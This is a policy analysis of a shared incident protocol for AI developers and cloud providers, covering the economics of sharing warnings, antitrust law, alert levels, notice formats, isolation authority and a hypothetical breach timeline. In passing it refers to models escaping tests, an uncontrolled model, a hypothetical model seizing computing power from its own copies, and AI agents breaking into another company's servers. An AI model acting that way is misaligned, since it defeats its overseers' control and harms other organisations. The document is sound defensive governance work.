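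This argument comes from economic theory, and Mengesha doesn't measure what companies spend on preparedness. Refiners in Houston faced the same temptation and responded by requiring every member to prepare and charging the plant that receives help. That fits Mengesha's view that companies resist real constraints unless the rules seem fair, make technical sense and apply equally to their competitors. Mengesha would judge a voluntary arrangement by whether it is better than having none, which seems a reasonable standard when no authority can enforce a better one.

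### A model of two rivals

A simple repeated game shows when sharing could last without anyone enforcing it. All the numbers are illustrative.

Suppose two developers share a cloud, and in every period each has one incident that the other should know about. A notice saves the recipient an amount b and costs the sender c, which includes the business the sender would have won from its rival's trouble. If both always share, each gains b − c per period.

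A company that withholds a notice while its rival keeps sharing gains the full b in that period. Assume for now that the rival always finds out and never shares again, so the company gains nothing afterwards. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company puts on the next period compared with this one. Sharing for ever is then worth:

(b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − δ)

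Sharing lasts if this is at least b, the gain from withholding once. That simplifies to:

δ ≥ c/b

With b = 10 and c = 7, δ must be at least 0.7. At exactly 0.7, sharing is worth (10 − 7)/(1 − 0.7) = 10, the same as withholding.

In reality rivals often won't find out. Let d be the probability that they discover a withheld incident. Withholding saves c now, and with probability d it destroys the gains from all later periods. Sharing lasts if:

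c ≤ dδ(b − c)/(1 − δ)

If rivals discover only one withheld incident in five (d = 0.2), δ must be about 0.92, which means a company would have to care almost as much about the next period as about this one.

δ depends partly on how often incidents happen. Suppose a company values a gain one year away at 90% of the same gain today. If incidents worth sharing happen once every three years, δ is 0.9³, or about 0.73, which is enough only when discovery is nearly certain. For δ to reach 0.92, incidents would have to happen at least once every nine months or so. This is a reason to include near misses in an arrangement, since they give each company more frequent proof that the other is still sharing. The chance that the relationship ends for other reasons also lowers δ.

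The model also shows why a long record of sharing small incidents might be poor evidence that a company will share a serious one. Suppose a notice usually costs the sender 7, but one day a company suffers a theft so embarrassing that reporting it would cost 40. The company still gains only 3 per future period from the arrangement, so even if withholding were certain to be discovered, it would share only if δ were at least 0.93. The rival's benefit from the notice doesn't affect this decision, so the first warning a company withholds could be the most important one.

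If c is greater than b, no value of δ is enough, because both companies lose by sharing. This could easily happen between close competitors. If nearly every customer who leaves OpenAI goes to Anthropic, then when a warning from Anthropic helps OpenAI keep customers, Anthropic misses out on nearly as much business as OpenAI saves. Lawyers' fees and embarrassment might then push c above b. The public could still gain a great deal from the warning, but b includes only what the rival saves.

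### What would change the result?

Confidentiality and legal protection both lower c. If customers never learn who sent a notice, fewer leave, and if a court can't use the notice against the sender, it adds nothing to the cost of a lawsuit. Neither measure makes up for the business the sender would have won from an unprepared rival. Audits raise d, because an auditor with access to a company's records may find an incident that the rival would have missed.

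| Situation | c | d | Lowest δ at which sharing lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals discover every withheld incident | 7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Rivals discover one in five | 7 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| The same, with confidentiality and legal protection | 4 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| Audits that find half, without other protection | 7 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Audits, confidentiality and legal protection | 4 | 0.5 | 0.57 |

In this example, halving the secrecy around withheld incidents is less effective than cutting the cost of a notice, but that result depends entirely on the numbers used. Confidentiality can also hinder audits, because if every notice is anonymous, nobody can see which member never sends one. A trusted body could hold the names, as Britain's financial regulators do for banks affected by a cloud incident.

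A mandate adds a penalty that doesn't depend on the rival's goodwill. If the fine for a withheld incident is p, the expected fine is dp, and a company will report whenever dp is at least c. With c = 7 and d = 0.2, the fine has to be at least 35, five times what the notice costs. A large enough fine works even when c is greater than b. With c = 12 and the same d, it would have to be at least 60.

Mengesha proposes something similar for emergency plans. Companies would file their intended responses with a public registry, and might post a bond that they lose if they fail to act when the triggers in their plans are met. Good plans could also earn them lighter regulation, public computing resources or government contracts. These rewards would help with preparation, but a company would still have to notice the incident.

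The model leaves out honest mistakes. Failing to notice an incident looks much like hiding it, so a rival that ended the arrangement at the first suspicion would often be punishing a mistake. Two real companies are also unlikely to have equally good security, and the safer one would send fewer warnings and might resent receiving so many. Companies sometimes disclose more than the model predicts. On the day OpenAI found out what its agents had done, it told Hugging Face, although no continuing exchange of notices depended on its doing so.

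### What competition law worries about

Competition law is mainly about companies that stop competing. A notice that somebody is trying stolen passwords on a provider's management layer hardly affects competition, since rivals can all protect themselves and keep competing. A message about prices, the number of chips a company will have next quarter or the release date of its next model is much riskier. A rival that knew OpenAI's next model was six months away could raise its prices or slow its own work. An agreement to delay products is the riskiest, because customers would have to wait longer for them, whatever the companies' motives.

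One emergency could involve all of these. A developer whose weights have been stolen might warn its rivals how the theft was done, mention that it has shut down a third of its machines, and suggest that everyone postpone new releases for a month. The warning is fine, but disclosing the shutdown and proposing the delay could lead competition authorities to investigate.

### The American position

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits to it. A technical warning should pass this test easily. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce the law, said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to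 raise antitrust concerns.

In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They were still working on new ones in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the update should cover.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides more specific protection. It exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats and defences, or help each other deal with a threat, for cybersecurity purposes. It also protects them from lawsuits over the sharing, but not over the security failure behind it. The exemption does not cover price fixing or exchanging customer lists or future business plans.

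The Act may not last much longer. Its original ten-year term ended in 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse and renewed it for short periods. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that it was due to expire again on 11 December 2026. Thirty-five business groups wanted the annual defence bill to include a ten-year renewal, which was in the House of Representatives' version but not the Senate's. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to limit the federal cybersecurity agency, which he says has threatened free speech.

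A lapse wouldn't make warnings illegal, since they would again be judged under the rule of reason. But it could lead a cautious lawyer to delay one by a day, and the business groups argue that fast sharing depends on legal certainty. The Act also covers some AI incidents more clearly than others. An AI agent breaking into another company's servers is a cyber threat on almost any reading, but a prompt that gets a model to help design a biological weapon probably isn't, and neither is a power failure.

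### The European position

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition, but exempts arrangements whose benefits outweigh the harm. To qualify, the companies must show that the restriction is indispensable, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit and that real competition survives. Exchanging information can break the rule even without a formal agreement. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat current prices, capacity and future product plans as commercially sensitive, and a single exchange may be enough to break the rule.

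European law also encourages companies to share warnings. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, requires member states to let organisations voluntarily exchange information on threats, weaknesses and near misses. The directive has no equivalent of the American antitrust exemption, so companies have to check that they exchange only technical information.

Companies that cooperate on technology can break competition law by agreeing not to outdo each other. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers had held technical meetings about a system for cleaning diesel emissions, and had agreed not to compete on cleaning emissions better than the law required. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, such as a common design for the system's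 filler neck. AI developers could make the same mistake if they agreed on a minimum standard of security and this became an understanding that nobody would exceed it.

### The argument over an exemption

American politicians and companies have proposed antitrust exemptions that vary widely in scope. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would cover AI companies that share threat information. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) favour a bill to stop antitrust law deterring legitimate work on security risks. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

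AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's unfriendly response. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

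A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, which could have harmed their paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit is about the pace of development, so it is weak evidence about the legal risk of sharing an incident notice. It might still make these companies nervous about meeting with each other.

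In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether rivals need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety. It published the experts' answers without names in *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

Most of the experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One said industries had long set anticompetitive standards and justified them on safety grounds. Another thought leaving the law unchanged might deter some useful cooperation, but preferred that to complicating it with special exceptions, and suggested a standards organisation instead. A third wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lack the right incentives. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination, fearing a "slippery slope" without clear rules.

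One expert disputed that existing law could weigh safety against competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against each other on price and argued that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. On this view, developers that slowed down to keep people safe might not be able to use that as a defence. The expert wanted guidance from the agencies, which can change it more easily than Congress can change a law.

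If most of the panel thought ordinary law could handle even a coordinated slowdown, it should handle a warning about stolen passwords under a joint emergency plan much more easily. However, the Chamber didn't ask about warnings, and it doesn't say how many experts replied. The lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law gives developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

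### Which parts of a plan need clearance?

| Part of a joint emergency plan | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of an attack method, stolen credentials or a software flaw | Low | It is technical and helps everyone keep operating |
| Warning that a model has escaped from a test, and how | Low, if it leaves out unreleased products | Rivals need the method and don't need the launch date |
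| Contact lists and joint exercises | Low, with a fixed agenda | The main danger is what people discuss in the breaks |
| How long an outage will last | Moderate | It can reveal how much capacity a rival has |
| Who gets scarce machines first | Needs clearance if rivals agree it among themselves | It divides up something they all need in order to compete |
| Joint refusal to deal with a supplier or customer | Needs clearance | It could amount to a boycott |
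| Joint pause in training or delay to a release | Needs clearance, and possibly legislation | It limits what customers can buy |

A company that receives a warning can decide by itself to pause training or withdraw a product, but it risks breaching competition law if it makes that decision depend on what its rivals do. The sender should therefore describe the hazard in the warning and leave out its own commercial plans. To handle outages and machine shortages, each tenant can deal separately with the cloud provider, which already knows every tenant's capacity.

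For the riskier parts, American companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. A business review letter states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposal. In 2014 the Justice Department gave a favourable answer to CyberPoint, a company planning a platform for sharing information about cyber incidents. In the EU, companies normally assess their own agreements, but the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

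These procedures are too slow to start during an emergency. In March 2020 the American agencies promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days, but even that would have been far too long for the Hugging Face break-in. Developers that want to agree on an order of priority, or on when they would all suspend a service, would have to get the authorities' answer before anything goes wrong.

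## What would a shared incident protocol contain, and how would it run?

A shared incident protocol would be a short joint emergency plan for one cloud. In it, the provider and its AI tenants would agree who warns whom, what a warning must include and who may disconnect which machines. Existing rules and proposals offer a model for most of the plan, but the thresholds and time limits have no close precedent, so the ones below are illustrations.

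| Part | Existing model | Illustrative addition |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Britain's REPPIR rules, under which other employers on a site must inform the operator and join its tests | Full members and registered tenants |
| Shared systems | The clear boundaries for sharing that *AI Security Priorities* recommends | A list of five systems |
| Severity levels | The four classes of emergency at American reactors | Triggers and deadlines for a cloud |
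| First notice | Google's breach notices and Britain's rules for critical third parties | A short form without the victim's name |
| Neutral coordinator | FS-ISAC, the banks' centre for exchanging warnings | A night desk that matches notices |
| Isolation | AWS's right to suspend part of an account | An order agreed with each tenant |
| Evidence | Common practice in computer security | A copy outside the affected cloud |
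| Government | Reporting laws and the White House instruction | A phone call from Level 3 upwards |
| Confidentiality | The electricity companies' non-disclosure agreement | Permission that starts with a notice |
| Review | REPPIR's report after each test | A joint report within 30 days |

### Who joins, and which systems count

The smallest useful group is the provider, the frontier developers that keep model weights in its cloud, and a neutral coordinator that they all trust to receive incident notices and pass on only what each needs. A small group can agree quickly and is less likely to leak information. But it would leave out start-ups and foreign developers that depend on the same management layer, and its members could win customers from those developers by advertising that they get better warnings.

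Two kinds of membership would reduce this problem. Full members would keep staff on call, join exercises and prepare lists of machines to isolate. Any other tenant could register a contact and receive technical warnings without those duties. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so registered tenants might receive the signs to look for and the fix, but no details of the investigation. Even if the law limits what a provider can tell a foreign company, the provider can still repair the shared system the company uses.

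The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI also has to decide whom to include. According to 李, it would set benchmarks to determine which models need evaluation, so Meta and developers of open models could come under its standards later. A published threshold is fairer than an invitation because newcomers can see what they have to do to join.

A developer that rents from four providers would need four protocols. Mengesha recommends making procedures compatible rather than uniform, which would suit this case. The levels and the notice form should be the same on every cloud, so that tired staff don't have to translate between them. Each provider could set its own isolation rules, though.

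The protocol could cover five shared systems:

- the management layer, including the software that checks identities
- power, cooling and network connections in shared buildings
- the software that the provider uses to update machines
- access by the provider's own staff
- the emergency support line

The list would exclude training methods, product plans and ordinary misuse of a chatbot. A longer list would cover more incidents but also require companies to reveal more. Some AI-specific items probably belong on it anyway. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, argues that incident response should cover models, prompts, tool permissions and decision authority as well as data. For example, if a provider uses AI agents to run its management layer, tenants need to know who can withdraw the agents' permissions.

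### Four levels of alarm

Each level needs a trigger that an engineer on duty can observe without first working out who is responsible.

| Level | Trigger | First notice | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | An unexplained change in a shared system, or unexplained access to a tenant's storage | To the coordinator, within four hours | Compare signs |
| 2. Alert | Confirmed unauthorised use of a shared system, or a shared service down for an hour | To all full members, within an hour | Save evidence and call in staff |
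| 3. Emergency | An intruder or an uncontrolled model has reached the machines of two or more organisations | To all full members, within 15 minutes | Isolate machines and call governments |
| 4. Severe emergency | Signs that model weights have left a developer's control, that the provider can't regain a shared system, or that lives are in danger | To all full members and governments, within 15 minutes | Officials join the response |

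China's 2025 emergency guidelines for generative AI services also define four levels of severity, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Three levels would be easier to remember, but the provider would then have to either ignore an unexplained account or treat it as a serious alert.

Sensitive triggers produce false alarms. Suppose that a real intrusion into the management layer happens once every five years and that the Level 1 trigger catches nine in ten. Suppose also that the trigger goes off for innocent reasons on one day in a hundred:

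Real alarms: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 a year

False alarms: 365 × 0.01 = 3.65 a year

Even this fairly good trigger produces about 20 false alarms for each real one. A Level 1 notice should therefore take an engineer an hour or two and not disconnect anything. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for AI companies' own incident response, distinguishes false alarms from alerts that correctly detect something harmless, such as an approved security test. A provider could prevent many of these harmless alerts by telling the coordinator about its tests in advance.

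Lowering the alarm level should be harder than raising it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidents, which usually end when somebody breaks the faulty connection, from incidents with an adversary that adapts. Automatic circuit-breakers that reset quickly suit accidents, but lifting containment before removing an adversarial threat exposes everyone to it again. Under the protocol, any full member could therefore raise the alarm to Level 2, but nobody could lower it from Level 3 without evidence that the intruder or faulty model was gone.

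Gruetzemacher's own three classes of response extend much further, to shutting down national networks and power supplies. Companies can't arrange such measures among themselves. The proposal also leaves out how to detect and verify an incident, work that would probably take up much of the first few hours in a cloud.

### What the first notice says

A first notice has to be quick to write and safe to send. It could contain the level, the shared system, the time and place of the observation, what the recipient should check, what the sender has already done, a phone number and the time of the next update. For example:

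> This is a Level 2 incident. At 02:00 we found unauthorised use of the management layer in our northern region. Please search your records since Wednesday for the attached account details. Do not restart affected machines. We have stopped all changes to the layer. We will send the next update at 05:00.

The sender may leave out the victim's name, the names of models, the amount of capacity lost, the cause and any view about fault. It should label guesses as guesses. *AI Security Priorities* also puts speed and usefulness ahead of completeness. Some early notices will be wrong, and a recipient may take a healthy machine out of service because of one. Corrections should therefore go through the same channel, and senders should not be penalized for mistaken notices sent in good faith.

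The channel can't depend on the provider's equipment, so members could use a conference line run by another company and a printed list of phone numbers, as long as someone checks the numbers every month.

### A coordinator that passes messages on

The coordinator's main job is to notice when two companies are describing the same incident. It also keeps the victim's name and sends each member the information it needs. It has no authority over the members, which makes it easier for rivals to accept but leaves it unable to force a reluctant provider to act.

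*AI Security Priorities* favours a dedicated centre for AI, similar to FS-ISAC, that would combine incident reporting, joint playbooks and contact with governments. It ranks information and incident sharing second in importance among AI security priorities. The rankings draw on the informed opinions of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, not on measured results.

The planned standards authority could also do the job. According to 李, the authority's possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list. Technical expertise would help, but the authority would also need staff on duty around the clock. A government agency could provide such staff, although companies might tell it less. The provider is the quickest choice, but its conflicts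 of interest make it poorly suited to holding rivals' confidential information.

Any coordinator would become an attractive target because it would hold a list of AI companies in trouble. It should receive notices but no model weights or complete logs, and it should delete victims' names once the review is over. Recipients of the notices would have to promise not to trade shares on what they learned. The coordinator could also record who opened each notice, which would make a leak easier to trace, though it wouldn't prevent one.

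### Who may disconnect what

Disagreement over authority could waste more time than any technical problem, so the protocol should name the person who decides on each action.

| Action | Who decides | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one's own machines from the cloud | The tenant, at any level | None needed |
| Stop changes to the management layer | The provider's duty engineer, from Level 2 | Notice to all full members |
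| Isolate machines on a tenant's list | The tenant, or the provider from Level 3 | Review every four hours |
| Disconnect a tenant's whole account | The provider's senior duty manager, from Level 3 | A call to the tenant first, if possible |
| Switch off a shared building | The provider's senior duty manager, from Level 3 | Notice to governments and a public explanation |
| Pause training or delay a product | Each developer alone | No discussion with rivals |

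O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's "Andon cord", which any worker can pull to stop the production line. They also describe a hypothetical case in which a model starts taking computing power from other copies of itself around 1 a.m. An automatic limit cuts off most customers when too many of them report bad answers. By 5 a.m., the security team finds that something has broken into customers' requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader consults the plan, shuts the model down without further permission, and alerts the government and the companies supplying the computing power.

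If junior staff have this authority, some of them will eventually shut down something harmless. Waiting for an executive would often be worse, because nobody can get model weights back once they have left the system. Automatic isolation is faster still and would suit a clear, irreversible danger, such as a very large unexplained transfer from a store of weights.

Each tenant would list its machines in the order in which the provider should isolate them. Storage for model weights might come first and a product used by hospitals last. A serious drawback is that the list would show the provider, which may also be a competitor, where the tenant keeps its most valuable work. The tenant could reduce this risk by giving the machines code names and not telling the provider what each one does.

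A developer might also worry that a provider would use an emergency to keep a rival's machines offline. An automatic four-hour limit on disconnection would prevent this, but it could let an intruder back in when it expired. As a reasonable compromise, the provider would have to explain to the coordinator every four hours why the machines were still offline, but the machines would not reconnect automatically.

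The protocol would also need to cover customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping a short list of safety-critical users who retain access, or who can switch to an older model, other software or human staff. They also want service contracts to make exceptions for emergencies, so that a company isn't under pressure to restart a dangerous product because it promised to keep it running.

### Evidence, officials and permission to speak

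At Level 2, everyone would stop deleting records and avoid restarting affected machines. Each party would store a sealed copy of its records, including the versions of any models involved, outside the affected cloud. An investigator chosen in advance could examine the provider's and the tenants' evidence together, so that no company would be the only judge of its own conduct. The arrangement would cost money even in years without incidents, and the investigator would need close access to companies' systems.

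Saving evidence sometimes conflicts with stopping the harm. O'Brien and colleagues note that defenders may learn more about an intruder who doesn't know they are watching. When model weights are at risk, watching for an extra hour could be very damaging, so containment should come first at Level 3 and above.

Confidential computing seals data off from the rest of the machine while a processor works on it, and may prevent even the cloud provider's administrators from reading it. This could protect weights from an intruder in the management layer, but *AI Security Priorities* says companies are unsure how to investigate an incident when they can't see inside the sealed area.

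From Level 3, each company would phone a named government contact and remain responsible for its own legally required reports. Calling earlier might bring useful intelligence, but it would also send officials most of the false alarms and could make companies reluctant to issue Level 1 notices. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends emergency channels between companies and governments. It also recommends emergency powers that start automatically when defined conditions are met, within limits set by the courts. Engineers can explain what an uncontrolled model might do, but elected governments and their officials should decide whether the danger justifies closing a service that millions of people use.

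Confidentiality clauses could stop the provider from telling tenants anything useful, so each member would sign a limited release in advance, which would take effect when somebody issued a notice. The release would cover technical signs, times and repairs, for defensive use only. Names, customer data and the contents of models would remain secret unless their owner agreed to share them. A broader release would allow faster help, but it would be harder to persuade a company's lawyers to sign it.

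The same release would help prevent collusion. The coordinator would reject any notice that mentioned prices, spare capacity or launch dates, and would keep a record of joint calls for the competition authorities. This would slow some conversations, and it wouldn't stop two executives from phoning each other privately, as they already can.

Within 30 days of closing an incident, the parties would review it together. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that outside auditors or even competitors might take part, because competitors have the right expertise. The parties could reasonably show a competitor only the findings on shared systems. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early-warning system, suggests four things to measure in exercises that would also suit a real incident: how long it took to assess the problem, how many parties adopted the fix, how long the intruder stayed,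 and how good the disclosures were.

### An invented emergency, from hour 0 to hour 72

Suppose two rival developers, Alder and Birch, rent from a cloud provider called Harbour. At 2 a.m. one Saturday in 2027, Harbour's staff notice something odd.

| Hour | What the parties know | What they send | What they withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harbour finds an administrator's account in its management layer that nobody can explain. Alder and Birch know nothing. | Harbour checks that no test is under way and sends the coordinator a Level 1 notice. | Harbour doesn't say which tenants the account could reach. |
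| 1 | Alder finds that somebody has opened one of its storage areas using permissions its staff didn't use. | Alder sends the coordinator its own Level 1 notice. | Alder doesn't say that the storage holds an unreleased model. |
| 2 | The coordinator sees that the times match. Harbour confirms that the strange account opened the storage. | Harbour declares Level 2 and sends all full members the account's details. | The notice leaves out Alder's name. |
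| 3 | Birch finds that the same account reached its machines two days earlier. | Birch reports the match, and the coordinator declares Level 3. | Birch doesn't describe the project on those machines. |
| 4 | Harbour has blocked the account, stopped changes to the management layer and isolated the listed machines. | Harbour tells members what it has stopped. All three companies have called their government contacts. | Nobody tells a rival how much capacity it has lost. |
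| 12 | Alder finds an unexplained transfer and can't rule out the theft of some weights. | Alder declares Level 4. Other members hear that they should check their own outgoing transfers. | Only the government and the investigator learn which model it was. |
| 30 | Harbour wants to reopen the management layer. The investigator compares both developers' records and finds a second strange account. | The coordinator tells members that the layer will stay closed. | Neither developer sees the other's records. |
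| 48 | Harbour has removed both accounts. The investigator thinks that part of Alder's model was stolen, but not all of it. | Harbour and Alder make short public statements. Members get a fuller list of signs to check. | The statements leave out details that would help another intruder. |
| 72 | Most services are running normally. Nobody is sure yet who was responsible. | Each company sends the investigator a written account that separates facts from guesses. | The companies keep their trade secrets and commercial plans. |

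Without a protocol, the response would probably start to go wrong at hour 2. Harbour would see one strange account and Alder one strange log-in, and neither would look like an emergency on its own. Alder would probably open a support request and change its passwords, perhaps through the same management layer the intruder controlled. Harbour's contract might require a warning only after confirming a breach of a customer's data, so its staff could spend the whole day investigating before telling anyone. Birch might spend that day copying a new model onto the exposed machines.

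At hour 4, Birch would mistake Harbour's emergency measures for an ordinary outage. Its engineers might restart everything to get a product working again, and lose the evidence. At hour 30, Harbour would have angry customers and strong reasons to reopen. It would miss the second account, because only the two developers' combined records revealed it.

Birch needed the warning at hour 2, and legal deadlines wouldn't ensure that. Even if New York's law covered this theft, its 72-hour period would start when Alder discovered the theft at hour 12 and end at hour 84.

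The example favours the protocol because Harbour and Alder both notice something within an hour. If they had missed the signs, as OpenAI's staff missed the significance of several signs in 2026, the protocol would not have started. The intruder also reached Birch two days before anyone raised an alarm, so the protocol could limit the damage but not prevent it. Birch could probably also guess Alder's identity. But if the strange account had turned out to be one that an engineer had forgotten about, the members would have lost only a few hours' work.

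### How often would each developer lead an exercise?

Companies can easily write an incident plan and never use it, but an exercise would show whether the plan works. A piece in Tech Policy Press (2024) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked detailed plans for incidents after a model's release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic half marks for its incident procedures. Anthropic had promised to develop procedures and run exercises, but its policy didn't mention sharing information with outsiders during an incident. Companies may have better plans that they don't publish, and California has since required published frameworks.

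The developers could take turns to lead, as neighbouring American reactors do. With n developers and one exercise every t months, each leads once every n × t months. Four developers on the reactors' two-year cycle would each wait:

4 × 24 = 96 months, or eight years

With an exercise every quarter, the wait would be:

4 × 3 = 12 months, or one year

| Number of developers | Exercise every two years | Every six months | Every quarter |
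|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 4 | 8 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 8 | 16 years | 4 years | 2 years |

Eight years is far too long for the AI industry, because most of the people who led the last exercise would probably have changed jobs and the models and chips would be several generations newer. Reactors change much more slowly, and their operators also test their own plans between turns.

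The quarterly rota costs more. Suppose that leading an exercise takes a developer 200 hours of staff time and joining somebody else's takes 30. A full round for one of the four developers would then take:

200 + (3 × 30) = 290 hours

That is 290 hours a year on the quarterly cycle, or about 36 hours a year if the round takes eight years. 290 hours is little for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, but it could be a lot for a start-up, which is a good reason to let registered tenants watch without taking a turn. The provider would have to take part in all four exercises a year, though one of them might also count towards the exercises that British financial regulators require.

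The leader shouldn't choose its own scenario, since it would be tempted to pick one it could handle. The coordinator could choose it instead, using cases from several companies. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), a paper on a method for tracing how a system's controls can fail, suggests that AI companies share the resulting accident scenarios with governments for use in exercises. The method could also include cloud providers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes some suitable subjects, such as an employee trying to steal weights or an intruder tampering with training software.

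Some exercises should start without warning at an awkward hour. Others should simulate emergencies at two developers at once, so that they compete for Harbour's few available engineers. A company that failed part of an exercise would have to repeat that part within a month, and the other members would learn that it had failed but not the details. These consequences might tempt companies to make the exercises easy, so the investigator should grade them.

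### How other designs compare

Mengesha's Scenario Response Registry would cover much more than one cloud. A public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies, chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan describing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Filings would be dated, follow a standard form and be checked for gaps and overlaps. The scenarios would be widely available, but only the relevant organisations could see the plans.

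The registry's main advantage is that it could reveal conflicts before an emergency, such as Alder and Birch both planning to move to the same spare machines. It could also start small, with a set of scenarios, some willing companies, a reviewer and regular exercises. But the scenarios might be too narrow, and companies or officials might influence which ones are chosen to suit themselves. A plan filed in advance also doesn't fit the details of a real incident, such as two strange log-ins on a Saturday morning. The registry would therefore work better as a check on the protocol than as a replacement for it.

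Another approach would divide the first three days by type of work. The developer would save evidence in the first six hours, outsiders would check its account by the end of the first day, officials would make the major decisions on the second day, and the public would get an explanation on the third. This is a sensible way to keep a company from settling on a convenient story too soon. But it suits a puzzling result in one company's laboratory better than an intruder in a shared cloud, because warnings to rivals might have to wait for officials.

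Chatham House recommends that governments negotiate agreements before a crisis and activate them when one begins. Each agreement would have a fixed core, parts that can change to fit the emergency, and enforcement by existing bodies. Chatham House's example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on gases used in refrigeration, which countries could adopt fairly quickly because a draft had been ready for years. A cloud protocol could use the same structure, with the notice form as its fixed core and separate parts for outages, thefts and uncontrolled models. But an agreement between governments would mostly help after the first few days.

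The framework by O'Brien and colleagues dates from 2023, when few people had written about what to do after releasing a dangerous model. It describes five tools for developers: blocking users, limiting how often they can use a model, removing abilities, banning certain uses, and shutting the model down. It remains a good guide for a single company that still controls its model. In its hypothetical case, the developer afterwards pushes its rivals to agree not to release comparable models until they have suitable tests. Rivals would now want legal clearance before discussing such an agreement.

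The simplest option is for each tenant to negotiate better terms with its provider. Harbour could promise to warn Alder within an hour and agree with it on which machines to isolate first. Courts already enforce such contracts, and rivals would not have to meet. But a large developer could probably get these terms more easily than a small one, and Alder's contract would not protect Birch.

| Design | Who has to agree | When Birch would probably hear | Why companies might comply |
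|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocol | The provider, its AI tenants and a coordinator | Hour 2 | Contracts and exercises |
| Scenario Response Registry | A public authority and willing organisations | Only as early as Harbour's filed plan promised | Bonds and rewards |
| Three days divided by type of work | Developers, outside experts and officials | On the second day, if officials approved | Pressure from officials |
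| Chatham House's prepared agreements | Mainly governments | After governments activated them | Existing enforcement bodies |
| *Deployment corrections* | One developer | When Alder chose to alert others | Company policy, or regulation if governments required it |
| Separate contracts | The provider and each tenant | When Harbour confirmed a breach affecting Birch | Contract law |

Harbour could put much of the shared protocol into its separate contracts with Alder and Birch by attaching the same emergency annex to each. Alder and Birch would then owe their duties to Harbour and wouldn't need to sign anything with each other. They would still need a coordinator for incidents in which Harbour was at fault, or in which the intruder had moved on to another cloud.
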